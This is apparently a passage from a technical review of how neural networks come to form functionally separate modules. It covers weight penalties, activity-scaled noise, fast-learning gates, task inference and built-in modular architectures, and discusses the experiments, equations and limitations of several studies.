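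Parts of a network that look separate in a diagram don't necessarily do separate jobs. A network trained with the same method to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules. All three contributed to every answer, so removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the length penalty and swapping to a recurrent network of 400 units that learned the 20 tasks described earlier. Units with similar roles ended up near each other, which didn't happen with an L1 penalty or no penalty. Since such networks form functional clusters anyway, this result is mainly about where the clusters sit and doesn't establish that the tasks were easier to separate.

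*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, October 2026) provides more direct evidence about function. Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained networks on five calculations with the same two binary numbers, *a* and *b*: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Each calculation had its own outputs. They measured how much each weight affected each calculation, then kept at most the quarter of the weights in each layer that most affected one calculation and set the rest to zero.

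Without a penalty, the remaining weights only partly preserved the calculation. With a strong L1 penalty, far fewer weights preserved nearly all of it, while accuracy on the other calculations fell. A penalty on squared weights left larger subnetworks that performed worse. The separate outputs can't explain the difference, because the unpenalised networks had them too.

The separation was concentrated near the output. Shi and colleagues scored each important weight by how much its influence was limited to one calculation. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with the strong L1 penalty. Weights in the first layer remained much more shared between calculations. The late layers are therefore the first place to look for separation after adding an L1 penalty.

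### Noise that grows with activity

A penalty can also act on the units' activity. In December 2025, Qian and colleagues reported that noise inside a network can separate it into subnetworks, depending on how the noise varies with activity. They used gradient descent to train networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on the four independent functions described earlier. The networks learned all four functions together, without switching between tasks.

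Another experiment added random noise to each hidden unit's activity *h*, with a variance proportional to |*h*|^α. With α = 0, every unit gets the same amount of noise, and the networks stayed as mixed as they were without noise. With α = 1 or α = 2, more active units get more noise, and the connections separated into four groups, one per function. If the connections between these groups are close to zero in every layer, removing one group can harm only its own function, so the connections are unusually good evidence here that the network computes the functions separately.

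The effect of the noise on the loss is easy to work out for one hidden layer. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight from hidden unit *j* to output *i*, and let ηⱼ be the noise in unit *j*, with average 0 and variance σ²|*h*ⱼ|^α. The noise changes output *i* by

Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼηⱼ

The noise in different units is independent, so when this sum is squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish. Adding up the outputs gives the average increase in squared error:

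σ² Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ² |*h*ⱼ|^α

Training with noise thus has the same average effect as adding this penalty to the loss. For deeper networks, Qian and colleagues approximated the effect by summing one such term per layer. Networks trained with the summed penalty and no noise also separated, for both α = 1 and α = 2.

Penalising activity alone worked as well, but left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because a unit with small outgoing weights incurs almost no penalty for being active, so it can become active again.

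The penalty still allowed mixing where the task required it. When the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network combined them in its first layer and kept four separate groups after that. When the task required combining two of the functions' results, the network combined them only in the last layer. A network for the retina task would need the second arrangement, with the two sides separate until the final AND or OR.

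### Why weight decay has no preference

With α = 0, the activity term is 1 however active the unit is, and the penalty becomes σ² Σ *w*ᵢⱼ². This is ordinary weight decay, which many training procedures include by default. It has the same value for a separated layer and a rotated version of that layer, in which each new unit is a mixture of the old ones. Rotation changes the individual weights but preserves the sum of their squares, just as turning an arrow changes its coordinates but not its length.

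Suppose a network has to copy two independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, to two outputs. A separate network gives each input its own hidden unit. A mixed network uses (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/√2, and its output layer reverses the mixture. Leaving out constant factors and biases, the penalties are:

| Penalty | Separate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights (weight decay) | 4 | 4 |
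| Absolute weights (L1) | 4 | 5.66 |
| Squared outgoing weights times squared activity, linear units | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The same, with activity that can't be negative | 2.67 | 4.67 |

The last two rows differ because of the baseline that non-negative units need to keep their activity from falling below zero, as in the theory from *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. The baseline here is 1 for a single input but √2 for the mixture, because the mixture's lowest value is −√2.

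The experiments by Qian and colleagues fit this pattern. Linear networks stayed mixed even with α = 2. The networks that separated had leaky ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units, which level off at high activity, separated less.

The rotation argument rules out only a direct preference for separation. In a network with nonlinear units, rotating a hidden layer usually changes the output, so weight decay may still favour one solution over another indirectly. It did so in the earlier example with ships and aeroplanes, where the separable network happened to have smaller weights. In Qian and colleagues' nonlinear networks, however, weight decay produced no separation.

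Weight decay can still raise structural scores. Lange and colleagues predicted from the same symmetry that weight decay would barely affect Q, but found that it raised Q. Filan and colleagues found that both weight decay and L1 penalties made networks more clustered before pruning, but less clustered relative to their shuffled copies. This suggests that the penalties changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement.

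Dropout is harder to judge because it has had two different effects. Switching off a unit at random creates noise whose variance grows with the square of the unit's activity, much like α = 2, and dropout separated the four functions. In Lange and colleagues' digit networks, however, it raised Q by turning units into near-copies of each other. Only a removal test would show which effect has occurred.

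### What separation costs in data and accuracy

Noise that separates a network into subnetworks can also make it less accurate, which is one reason the minimum protocol requires matched performance. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (before scaling by activity) roughly balanced separation and accuracy. The penalty avoids the slower learning that noise causes, but its strength still needs tuning against accuracy.

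The amount of data required may be a bigger obstacle, because the number of training examples needed for separation grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that an output depends on only one input, a network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the other inputs has no effect. If *m* examples are enough to cover one input, covering *D* inputs at the same density takes roughly *D* × *m*^*D* examples. With *m* = 10, that is 200 examples for two functions and 40,000 for four.

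An experiment with a small dataset could therefore miss an effect that would appear with a larger one. Someone who already knows how the task divides can avoid this problem by building the separation into the network, since each part then needs to learn a function of only one input.

### Penalties combined with alternating tasks

None of these studies combined an L1, length or activity penalty with alternating tasks under gradient descent. Clune and colleagues combined a penalty with changing goals, but they used evolution. Chen and Murata used gradient descent and alternated image categories, but they multiplied the weights by 0.99, which is a form of weight decay, the only penalty here that doesn't directly favor separate subnetworks.

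An L1 penalty might preserve a separation between subnetworks, even though it couldn't have created one. In the 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues, the penalty on squared weights pulled the network back to the mixed solution, (½, ½), once alternation stopped. An L1 penalty equals 1 for both that solution and the modular one, (1, 0), so it wouldn't pull the weights back.

The penalty might also erase the idle task. During an aeroplane block, weights that only the ship task needs don't help, but the penalty still shrinks them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an L1 penalty of strength 0.001, an idle weight of 0.5 would reach zero after 5,000 steps. The switching interval has to be much shorter than that, or the penalty, rather than the tasks, will cause forgetting.

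The penalty that Qian and colleagues derived could work better in this respect. If a task cue silences the ship units completely during aeroplane blocks, their activity is zero, and so is the penalty on their outgoing weights. Testing whether any of this happens would require four groups of networks, trained on alternating or mixed tasks, with or without the penalty, and all given the same removal test.

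## Adding gates that learn faster than the weights

The clearest evidence that alternating training can split a network into subnetworks comes from Sandbrink and colleagues' model, described in the first section, which has two gated paths and receives no task cue. Training penalises the model's gates instead of its connections.

Gradient descent trains both the weights and the gates, but the gates learn faster. Penalties discourage negative gates and limit the total size of the gates. Under these conditions, the network starts in the forgetful regime, where it rewrites its weights after every task switch, and then moves into the flexible regime, where mainly the gates change.

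### Why the gates have to change with the task

In the earlier two-weight example, both gates were in effect fixed at 1, and the gap between the weights never changed. If the output is instead *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the gates, the gap can change when the gates are unequal.

Unequal gates don't help separate the weights if the gates stay fixed. Suppose the weights start at 0.3 and 0.1, the gates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on task A, where the output should be 1, widens the gap between the weights by 0.016. A step on task B, where the output should be −1, then narrows it by 0.025, because the error has changed sign while the first gate is still larger. To keep widening the gap, the first gate has to be larger during A and the second during B.

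Gradient descent moves the gates in that direction. A gate's update is the error multiplied by its path's weight, so in the step on A the first gate would rise three times as much as the second. In the step on B, where the error is negative, the first gate would fall more than the second. Even a small difference between the weights therefore makes the gates respond differently to the two tasks.

### The feedback loop

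Sandbrink and colleagues reduced the full model to a few quantities by measuring how much of each task's correct computation each path contains. The specialisation of the weights, *w*, is 1 if each path contains one task and none of the other, and 0 if the paths are identical. The separation of the gates is *c* = *c*₁ − *c*₂, which is 1 when only the first path is open and −1 when only the second is. If both tasks are equally well separated, these quantities follow

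τ_w d*w*/d*t* = ½*c*(ε_A − ε_B)

τ_c d*c*/d*t* = *w*(ε_A − ε_B)

Here ε_A is how much of task A's computation the output still lacks, with a negative value meaning an excess, and ε_B is the same for task B. The time constants τ_w and τ_c are inverse learning rates, so the gates learn quickly when τ_c is small.

During a block of A, ε_A − ε_B is positive until the network has solved the task. While it is positive, the weights specialise faster the further apart the gates are, and the gates separate faster the more specialised the weights are. This feedback starts slowly because the gates begin at ½ each and the weights begin close to zero.

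When the task changes to B, ε_A − ε_B turns negative while *c* is still positive, so the weights lose some specialisation. They regain it once *c* has changed sign as well. Fast gates keep this period short, which limits the loss.

### How much specialisation survives a switch

Dividing one equation by the other removes both the errors and the time, leaving τ_c *c* d*c* = 2τ_w *w* d*w*. For a network that is fully specialised before the switch, with *c* = 1 and *w* = 1, the solution is

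*w* = √(1 − (τ_c/τ_w)(1 − *c*²)/2)

Specialisation is lowest halfway through the switch, when *c* = 0. It falls only to 0.994 with the time constants from the main experiment (0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights), but to 0.707 when the two time constants are equal.

According to the formula, *w* returns to 1 if the gates go all the way to −1. But the gates stop moving once the error is zero, and by then both paths have also learned some of the new task, which Sandbrink and colleagues observed in their simulations. If the two gates always add up to 1, the size of this effect follows from the same equations:

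| | Fast gates (0.03 and 1.3) | Equal time constants |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation halfway through the switch | 0.994 | 0.707 |
| Gate separation when the error reaches zero | −0.98 | −0.26 |
| Specialisation at that point | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Share of the change in output from both paths learning the new task | 1% | 40% |

With equal time constants, then, a large part of each switch is ordinary overwriting, even in a network that starts out perfectly specialised.

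These figures are for a task with one dimension. A gate's gradient sums contributions from every dimension of the task, while the gradient for each part of the weights doesn't, so gates learn relatively faster on tasks with more dimensions, even at the same learning rate. With ten equally strong dimensions and equal time constants, the low point would be 0.975 instead of 0.707. Sandbrink and colleagues note that separate learning rates become unnecessary if the task has enough dimensions. In one of their simulations, which had ten outputs and equal time constants, the paths still specialised.

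### What the penalties do

One penalty applies to negative gates. The other is ½(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| − 1)², which is zero when the sizes of the gates add up to 1.

Without these penalties, the gates could produce both tasks from paths that each still mixed the two. Suppose one path contains 0.6 of task A and 0.4 of task B, and the other contains 0.4 of A and 0.6 of B. Gates of 3 and −2 produce task A exactly, and swapping the two values produces task B. If the gates have to be positive and add up to 1, the output is a weighted average of the two paths, so the gates can produce both tasks only if the paths differ at least as much as the tasks do.

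The penalties don't force the network to specialise, because it can keep both gates at ½ and rewrite the weights in every block without extra penalty. Any specialisation therefore has to come from the training. The penalties do make the gates compete, since one can rise above ½ without a penalty only if the other falls.

### The experiment and the scans

In the main experiment, a network with 20 inputs and 10 outputs trained on two tasks in 20 alternating blocks. The tasks required unrelated outputs for the same random inputs. In the early blocks, both paths adapted to the current task, the gates mostly drifted, and the loss became low only near the end of each block. Later, each path settled on one task and the gates did most of the switching. The network took less and less time to recover after a switch.

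A comparison network with slow gates and no penalties also reached a low loss in the early blocks, but it kept rewriting its weights and never reached the flexible regime. In a separate experiment with 30 blocks, the network with fast gates got faster at switching tasks with practice, as people do, while the comparison network got slower at it.

The comparison network differed in both gate speed and penalties, so it can't show which mattered. Sandbrink and colleagues also varied block length together with the gates' learning rate, and then block length together with penalty strength. They kept the total training time constant and measured how closely the final paths matched the tasks. Specialisation emerged when the blocks were long enough, the gates fast enough and the penalties strong enough.

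The effect of block length is the most important result here because only the schedule changed, while the tasks, network and amount of data stayed the same. Without a cue, the gates can learn which task is current only from recent errors, which are informative only if the task stays the same for a while. Very short blocks come close to mixed training and don't give the gates that information.

The scan by Sandbrink and colleagues shows that alternation can replace a cue in this model. Mixed training might separate the paths just as well if a cue set the gates, but they didn't test this.

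### Why longer blocks help

Longer blocks only increased overwriting in the one-weight model, but with gates they can help the paths specialise. The reason is in the equations for *w* and *c*.

Early in training the gates are nearly equal, so each block mostly reverses the changes that the previous one made to the weights' specialisation. But if the paths already differ slightly, the gates separate during a block by an amount roughly proportional to the time since the switch. The weights then specialise at a rate proportional to that separation, so the specialisation gained over the block is proportional to the square of its length. This gain also depends on the square of the error, which is positive for either task, so the next block adds to it instead of undoing it.

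Suppose the network gains one unit of specialisation in this way during a block of 1,000 steps. It gains two units over two such blocks, but four over a single block of 2,000 steps. Doubling the block length therefore doubles the gain for the same amount of training.

This calculation by Sandbrink and colleagues treats the error as constant during a block and assumes that blocks are short compared with the time the gates take to move. It explains why longer blocks can help, but it can't predict the best length. The benefit must stop at some length, because once the error is close to zero, further steps on the same task change almost nothing, and if the total amount of training is fixed, longer blocks mean fewer switches between tasks.

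### Paths for sub-problems

In another experiment, the network had three paths and alternated between three tasks, A + B, A + C and B + C, each the sum of two underlying computations. It never trained on A, B or C separately. Each path specialised in one of these computations, and the gates opened the two paths each task needed.

Gradient descent produced this result, which is close to what the hypothesis of modularly varying goals predicts. But much of it was built into the design, which had as many paths as there were sub-problems and added the paths together, just as the tasks added the sub-problems. The retina task would be a harder test because its goals combine the two sides with AND or OR.

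Sandbrink and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training on A, B and C separately and then switching to the sums. The network adapted quickly to the new combinations, turning off the path it didn't need. The comparison network, which had equally fast gates but no penalties, adapted much more slowly, so fast gates alone were not enough for quick adaptation.

The similarity of the tasks matters too. As the two tasks became more alike, specialisation declined gradually instead of disappearing at some threshold.

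An experimenter rarely knows how many paths to provide. With four paths and two tasks, the network spread each task over several paths and kept several gates open at once. Adding weight decay closed the extra gates and left one path per task. This happens because two identical paths with gates of ½ must each have the same weights as a single path with a gate of 1, which doubles the sum of squared weights. In an ordinary layer, weight decay doesn't directly favor either separate or mixed units, but here the limit on the gates means that it pushes each task into one path. Having too few paths is a more serious problem, because then no setting of the gates can reproduce every task.

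### Without built-in paths

Two explicit paths already give the network a separate path for each task. To test whether they are necessary, Sandbrink and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two fully connected linear layers, using 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. They made the second layer learn six times as fast as the first and applied the gate penalties to the second layer's weights.

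The second layer took over the role of the gates. For each output, it gave a large weight to a single hidden unit, and which unit it chose depended on the task. Each unit in the first layer came to match one task, so the network in effect had one set of hidden units for each task, and the second layer chose between them. Without the penalties, each output relied on several hidden units, and the pattern stayed the same when the task changed.

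This version is the most relevant to ordinary networks because its design didn't assign units to tasks. It still needed a faster second layer with its own penalties, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Scans of block length, second-layer speed and penalty strength showed the same pattern as in the network with explicit paths.

To measure specialisation, the researchers assigned each hidden unit to the task it matched best, then averaged within the groups. This sorting can make random units look somewhat specialised, so they also showed the second-layer weights before sorting, for ten seeds, and compared them with the network without penalties.

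Each task was a known table of weights, so the paths could be compared directly with the tasks. Other experiments will need a removal test, which has to be modified for a gated network. At the end of an A block, the gate on the path for B is almost closed, so removing that path changes very little, and the network fails task B whether or not the path is there. In the modified test, the experimenter removes a path, freezes the remaining weights, and lets only the gates adapt to each task before measuring the loss. If the paths are separable, the gates can restore one task but not the other.

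### A test on handwritten digits

Sandbrink and colleagues also tried the gated layer on images. They first trained a convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits, then attached two gated paths to its last 64 hidden units. One task used the usual labels. The other gave the even digits the labels 0 to 4 and the odd digits the labels 5 to 9, so a picture of a 7 had the label 8.

After the first few switches, the gated network quickly recovered its accuracy on the original labels, while the comparison network had to relearn them each time. The two gates also became active for different tasks. The same approach worked about equally fast with two ways of relabelling pictures of clothing, even though one shared more structure with the original labels.

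These results show that the mechanism works on top of a nonlinear network, but the test was easy. The network had already learned good features from the original task before alternation began. Both tasks used the same pictures and the same ten categories, and only the category names differed. The researchers added the gated layer by hand at the point where the tasks diverged. A network that has to learn its features during alternation, or learn which layer should separate, might behave differently.

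The gates also learned 2,000 times as fast as the weights, compared with about 43 times in the main linear experiment. The ratio will therefore probably need tuning for a new problem.

### Inferring the task by gradient descent

Gates are one way to let a network change its behaviour through a few variables. Hummos (2022), in *Thalamus*, used a short list of numbers that describes the current task and amplifies or suppresses the units of a recurrent network. The method has an explicit rule for when to change the weights:

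1. Train the weights on the current task while accuracy rises.
2. If accuracy suddenly falls more than 0.1 below its running average, freeze the weights and take gradient steps on the task description alone.
3. If accuracy recovers, continue with the new description. If it doesn't, treat the task as new and return to training the weights.

Sandbrink and colleagues' model has no such rule, because its gates and weights both learn all the time, at different speeds. The explicit rule protects the weights more completely while the network searches for a familiar task, but it requires the experimenter to choose a threshold.

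On a stream of five unlabelled tasks from neuroscience, *Thalamus* reports an average of 3.6 weight updates with this method, compared with 23.7 for a network that adapted only through its weights. Average accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.91. But the method needed 272 updates if the steps on the task description are counted, more than 11 times as many as the weights-only network. With the weights frozen, it solved 27% of ten unseen tasks, compared with 21%, but the spread between runs was larger than that difference.

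A test with contradictory labels shows the benefit more clearly. Hummos trained a network on three tasks with pairs of handwritten digits, then added two more that reused the pictures from the first two with the labels reversed. A method that infers the task from the picture can average at most 60%, because at best it gets half of the answers right on the four contradictory tasks and all of them on the fifth. Hummos gives about 59% for such methods, while *Thalamus* reached 96%. At test time, *Thalamus* received a labelled batch from each task to set the description, so the correct answers in that batch served as a cue.

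None of these scores measures whether units separated. Hummos, del Río and colleagues (2024) examined this directly in a simpler setting in *Gradient-based inference of abstract task representations for generalization in neural networks*. A recurrent network with 100 units had to predict the next number in a noisy sequence whose average alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 in blocks of 20 to 50 numbers. Only one of two versions of the network received a task cue during training.

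With the cue, different units became active for the two averages and stayed separate throughout training, whereas without it the active units overlapped. The cue added little information, because both networks received the previous five numbers, which made the current average easy to identify. A cue can apparently lead a network to divide its units even on a task it could learn without one.

The network without the cue also forgot slightly. Its error was 0.25 on the average from the last training block and 0.30 on the other, while the network with the cue had an error of 0.24 on both. After training, Hummos and colleagues froze all the weights, removed the cue, and let gradient descent set that input from the prediction errors. The network could still follow the changes. They identified active units by task variance and did not remove them, so the result shows that the units responded to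 different tasks, but not that the network could perform each task without the other's units. Both networks trained on alternating blocks, so it is unclear whether the cue would have had the same effect under mixed training.

### Fast gates in later networks

Sandbrink and colleagues suggested applying their approach to recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Several later methods use related ideas, but none directly repeats their experiment in a larger network.

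The closest is Gated Target Propagation, which Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, tested in October 2026. Each layer contains several parallel subnetworks, with a gate on every output unit of each one. The method calculates a target activity for every layer, uses one set of labelled examples to fit the gates to these targets, and then uses other examples to update the weights. It doesn't fit the gates by gradient descent. It adjusts them one at a time with a formula:

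gate = sign(*b*) × max(|*b*| − α, 0)/*a*

Here *a* is the average squared response of the unit before gating, and *b* is the average product of that response and the part of the target that the other subnetworks leave unexplained. The threshold α sets the gate to exactly zero when *b* is small. For example, if *a* is 1 and α is 0.1, the gate is 0.2 when *b* is 0.3 and closed when *b* is 0.05. A closed gate also stops the weights behind it from changing, which protects what they have learned.

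The networks learned a series of tasks, each of which was to tell two digits apart. After training, Njupoun and colleagues froze the weights and fitted new gates for each test using 64 examples. The gated networks' average accuracy on earlier tasks was 0.978, compared with 0.301 for an ordinary network and 0.456 for one with a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Tasks with no digits in common used almost unrelated gates, and repeated tasks used nearly identical ones.

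The gap in accuracy probably overstates how much more the gated network remembered. An accuracy of 0.301 is worse than guessing between the two digits, so the ordinary network was presumably answering with digits from other pairs. The gates also act on the output layer, where they can learn from a few labelled examples to suppress every digit outside the current pair. A useful comparison would be the ordinary network's accuracy after adjusting only its output weights on the same examples.

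The gated network also reached an accuracy of 0.851 on a completely unseen digit task by fitting only its gates, so a network can perform well after its gates adapt without having stored a solution to the task. The gap between familiar and unseen tasks was clearer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 0.895 on new combinations of familiar categories and 0.643 on an unseen task. Experiments with fast gates should include an unseen task, because this gap gives a better idea of what the weights have retained than accuracy on familiar tasks alone.

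For language models, the nearest equivalent is a method from May 2026 in which the prompt learns quickly and the model's weights learn slowly. *Learning, Fast and Slow* reports that on the HoVer-hard benchmark, the trained weights with the improved prompt scored 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for the weights alone and 10.6% for the prompt alone. On mathematics, almost all of the improvement came from the weights. The contributions of the prompt and the weights therefore varied with the task, but these scores don't measure whether different tasks came to use different weights.

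Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, used a separate statistical model to set the gates in recurrent networks. The model learns to divide each task into stages, such as waiting, seeing a stimulus and responding, and recognises familiar stages in new tasks. Each stage has its own component of the recurrent weights, and the model's current estimate of the stage determines how strongly each component contributes.

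Shan and colleagues trained their network on six related tasks in sequence, and it forgot less than networks trained with two earlier methods that restrict changes to the weights. It could also learn new tasks from a few examples by recombining components it already had. Unlike Sandbrink and colleagues' network, it received the task's identity, and its components were separate by design. Because the statistical model learns the stages without using the recurrent network's errors, it avoids the slow start of the feedback loop, in which neither the gates nor the weights can specialise until the other has begun to. But it works only if the stages can be recognised from the inputs and correct responses. When two stages looked the same, as waiting and remembering did in some of the tasks, the model merged them.

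## Starting from built-in modules

Even if a designer divides a network into modules before training, gradient descent may still spread every task over all of them. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* describes training a recurrent network with two predefined groups of units to hold two independent items in memory. Units responded to mixtures of the items unless training also penalised the mutual information between the groups, which is how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

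### When two modules divide the work

In the experiments with pairs of handwritten digits described earlier, two modules specialised only weakly even at a high Q. Béna and Goodman also looked for conditions that strengthen specialisation. They trained the networks on the whole problem without alternating between tasks, so any module that specialised did so in a sub-problem, recognising one of the digits.

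The first condition was that the sub-problems be separable in the data. When the two digits were usually the same, the modules did not specialise, because either digit revealed the other. Specialisation was stronger when each module received letters from its own part of the alphabet, probably because learning to recognise one set helped less with the other. By this standard, the ship and aeroplane tasks are poorly suited to producing specialisation, since both use the same pictures.

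Specialisation also depended on limited resources, but which resource had to be limited depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on the number of units. It appeared when the modules became too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

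Specialisation also depended on the output layer. In one design, each module had its own output layer and the more confident module gave the answer. Often a single module ended up making all the decisions, so it had to recognise both digits. A joint output layer led to more specialisation, as did a five-unit bottleneck in front of it.

Even a specialised module did not always represent only its own digit. When the digits appeared at different times, a module whose digit had not yet appeared began to represent the other one. When the input was noisy, which made it useful for the modules to keep exchanging information, specialisation in densely connected networks kept falling at every step. The weights stayed fixed during these changes, and Béna and Goodman did not test whether a long block on one task would recruit an idle module more permanently.

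### The division has to match the data

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly how modules learn in a case simple enough to solve, where the networks are linear and the data allow two ways of reaching the same answer.

Suppose every object is large or small, square or round, and red or blue. That makes eight objects, each described by three features with values of 1 or −1. The input also contains eight labels, one per object, and only the current object's label is switched on. The network has to output two of the features and the object's label. It can produce an output feature by copying the matching input feature, or by memorising the right value for each label. Jarvis and colleagues call the first solution systematic, because it also works for objects the network has never seen.

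Copying takes less data than relying on the labels, which requires all eight examples. Three examples are enough for copying if their features are linearly independent. This is true of 57% of random sets of three, while 91% of random sets of four and all sets of five contain three such examples.

Starting from small weights, a linear network with one hidden layer learns in modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength π grows as

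π(*t*) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λ*t*/τ)]

Here λ measures how strongly the mode's inputs and outputs vary together, δ measures how much its inputs vary, π₀ is the starting strength, and τ shrinks as the learning rate grows. A mode's strength stays low for a while, then rises steeply and levels off at λ/δ. Modes with a larger λ strengthen sooner. If an active label has the value 2, the eight objects give three values of λ: 1.5, 0.87 and 0.5.

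Only the fastest mode contributes to the output features, but it combines features and labels on both the input and the output side. The network therefore can't learn the rule for the features without also learning to use the labels. The cost shows up on new objects. Suppose training uses four of the eight objects, chosen so that the features are uncorrelated, and the correct output for an unseen object is 1:

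| Design | Output for the unseen object |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer for everything | 0.5 |
| One module for output features and one for output labels, both receiving all inputs | 0.5 |
| The same two modules, with features going only to the first and labels only to the second | 1 |

In the first two designs, half of the answer comes through labels during training, and the unseen object's label is never on during that time. The output still has the right sign, so a test that only counts correct signs would not detect the problem.

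When the outputs are divided, progress on the feature outputs no longer depends on progress on the label outputs, but the final solution for the features is the same as in the undivided network. Jarvis and colleagues also showed that giving the feature module even one block of label outputs couples the two kinds of output again. In this model, a module specialises fully only if its inputs and outputs contain nothing but the structure it is supposed to learn.

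Another experiment used a convolutional network on pictures of three stacked digits. The network had 30 outputs for identifying each digit separately and another 1,000 for identifying the whole number, from 0 to 999. In an undivided network, the error on the separate digits could not reach its minimum until the error on the whole number was low. In a network with two parallel branches, one for each kind of output, the digit branch learned independently and had almost no error on new pictures.

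Both branches received the whole picture, so this result is better than the linear model gives for divided outputs, probably because the pictures had no equivalent of the labels, no single input that identified the number as a whole. But if most ships in a set of pictures appear on blue water, a module intended for ships may learn to detect water instead, and the designer could not tell this from the network's layout.

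### Task A, then task B, then task A again

Neither of these studies returned to an earlier task, but an experiment from 2026 did. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, April 2026) described it, and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, June 2026) gave more details and controls. The two papers have the same tasks, networks and main results, so they count as one piece of evidence.

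In task A, the network had to learn where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The task's rule was that every plant's winter position was its summer position plus a fixed angle. Task B used six new plants. Its angle was the same as task A's in the "same" condition, slightly different in the "near" condition and very different in the "far" condition.

One network had a single group of 50 recurrent units. The other had two unconnected modules of 25 units each. One module received task A's plants, the other received task B's, and both fed a shared output layer. The networks trained on 305 sequences of trials from an experiment with people, going through each phase 100 times. When task A returned, the networks trained only on the summer positions, so their winter answers showed whether they still applied the old rule.

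Korte and colleagues measured transfer as accuracy on the first six winter trials of task B minus accuracy on the last six of task A. They measured interference as the share of winter answers that followed task B's rule after task A had returned. If A's rule is 30° and B's is 150°, and the best fit attributes 70% of the answers to A's rule and 30% to B's, interference is 0.3.

The results depended on the size of the starting weights, which the researchers multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 2. With large starting weights, the two designs behaved similarly. With small ones, the single network's accuracy on task A dropped after task B, most in the far condition, and its interference rose in both the near and far conditions. The modular network kept its accuracy on task A at every weight scale. But its transfer was low and barely changed with task similarity, so it gained little when both tasks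 had the same rule.

Korte and colleagues attribute the pattern to dimensionality, which they measured as the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the units' activity. Dimensionality fell sharply as the starting weights shrank, and tasks that share a few directions are more likely to interfere. This explanation is plausible because, with large random weights, different plants produce nearly unrelated activity across the 50 units, so adjusting the output for a new plant hardly disturbs the output for old ones. But the starting scale also changes how training proceeds, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of dimensionality. A shortage of weights can't explain the single network's forgetting, because it had 3,100 input and recurrent weights, compared with 1,850 in the modular network.

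### What the routing supplied

The modular network's good memory follows almost directly from its design. During task B, task A's module receives no input. Its units have no biases and their state resets between trials, so if the reset is to zero, as is usual, their activity stays at zero. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity entering it, so none of the weights into, within or out of the idle module can change, however long the block lasts. The tasks share only four of the network's 2,054 parameters, the biases of the output layer.

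Korte and colleagues found that, at small starting weights, the modular network represented tasks with the same rule in similar directions and tasks with different rules in increasingly separate ones. This is puzzling because if each task activates only its own 25 units, the two sets of activity are perpendicular even when the rules are identical. The June paper's main text describes comparing stimuli grouped by season, while its appendix describes comparing the tasks, so the measure may not reflect separation between tasks at all, though the forgetting results don't depend on it.

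The most informative control sent every input to both modules and changed nothing else, so the modules still had no connections between them. The modular network's advantage shrank, its task representations became more entangled, and their directions depended less on how similar the tasks were. The April paper says only that changes to the input routing left the general pattern intact, and the June paper's main text repeats this. But the control, which is in the June paper's appendix, shows that the routing produced part of the benefit. Some of the advantage remained, so separate recurrent connections may help a little even without the input routing.

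Connections between the modules mattered less than in Béna and Goodman's networks. Korte and colleagues could add half of the possible connections without losing the main pattern, and the tasks became clearly more entangled only near full density. Gradient descent made less use of the extra connections, perhaps because the plant tasks, unlike Béna and Goodman's task, never require the modules to exchange information.

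### A module that speeds up both tasks

Built-in modules can also help a network switch between tasks more quickly without giving each task its own part of the network. In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) added a feedforward module, loosely modelled on the cerebellum, to a recurrent network of 64 units. At each step, the module receives the input and the recurrent units' activity, passes them through a layer of 256 units, and outputs a number to add to each recurrent unit's input.

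The network received strings of zeros and ones. In one task it had to determine whether the last digit matched the one *N* − 1 places earlier, and in the other whether the last *N* digits contained an odd number of ones. *N* went up by one whenever accuracy passed 98%. Training switched tasks each time *N* reached a multiple of five, and the new task continued from that value of *N*. Each task had its own output weights.

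After a switch, the network with the extra module took 31 epochs on average to advance one level, while a purely recurrent network with about the same number of weights took 60. This faster recovery is probably just faster learning, because the module gave a similar advantage to networks that trained on a single task. On the matching task, those networks reached half of the highest level in 217 epochs with the module and 443 without it. On the odd-or-even task, they took 146 epochs with it and 300 without it. All of these averages come from three seeds.

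Both tasks depended on the added module. When Voce and colleagues silenced it after training, accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points on the matching task and 45 on the odd-or-even task, and retraining the output weights did not reverse the loss. The network seems to divide work by kind of computation rather than by task, with the recurrent units holding information for longer at high levels of the matching task and the module adjusting what they do.

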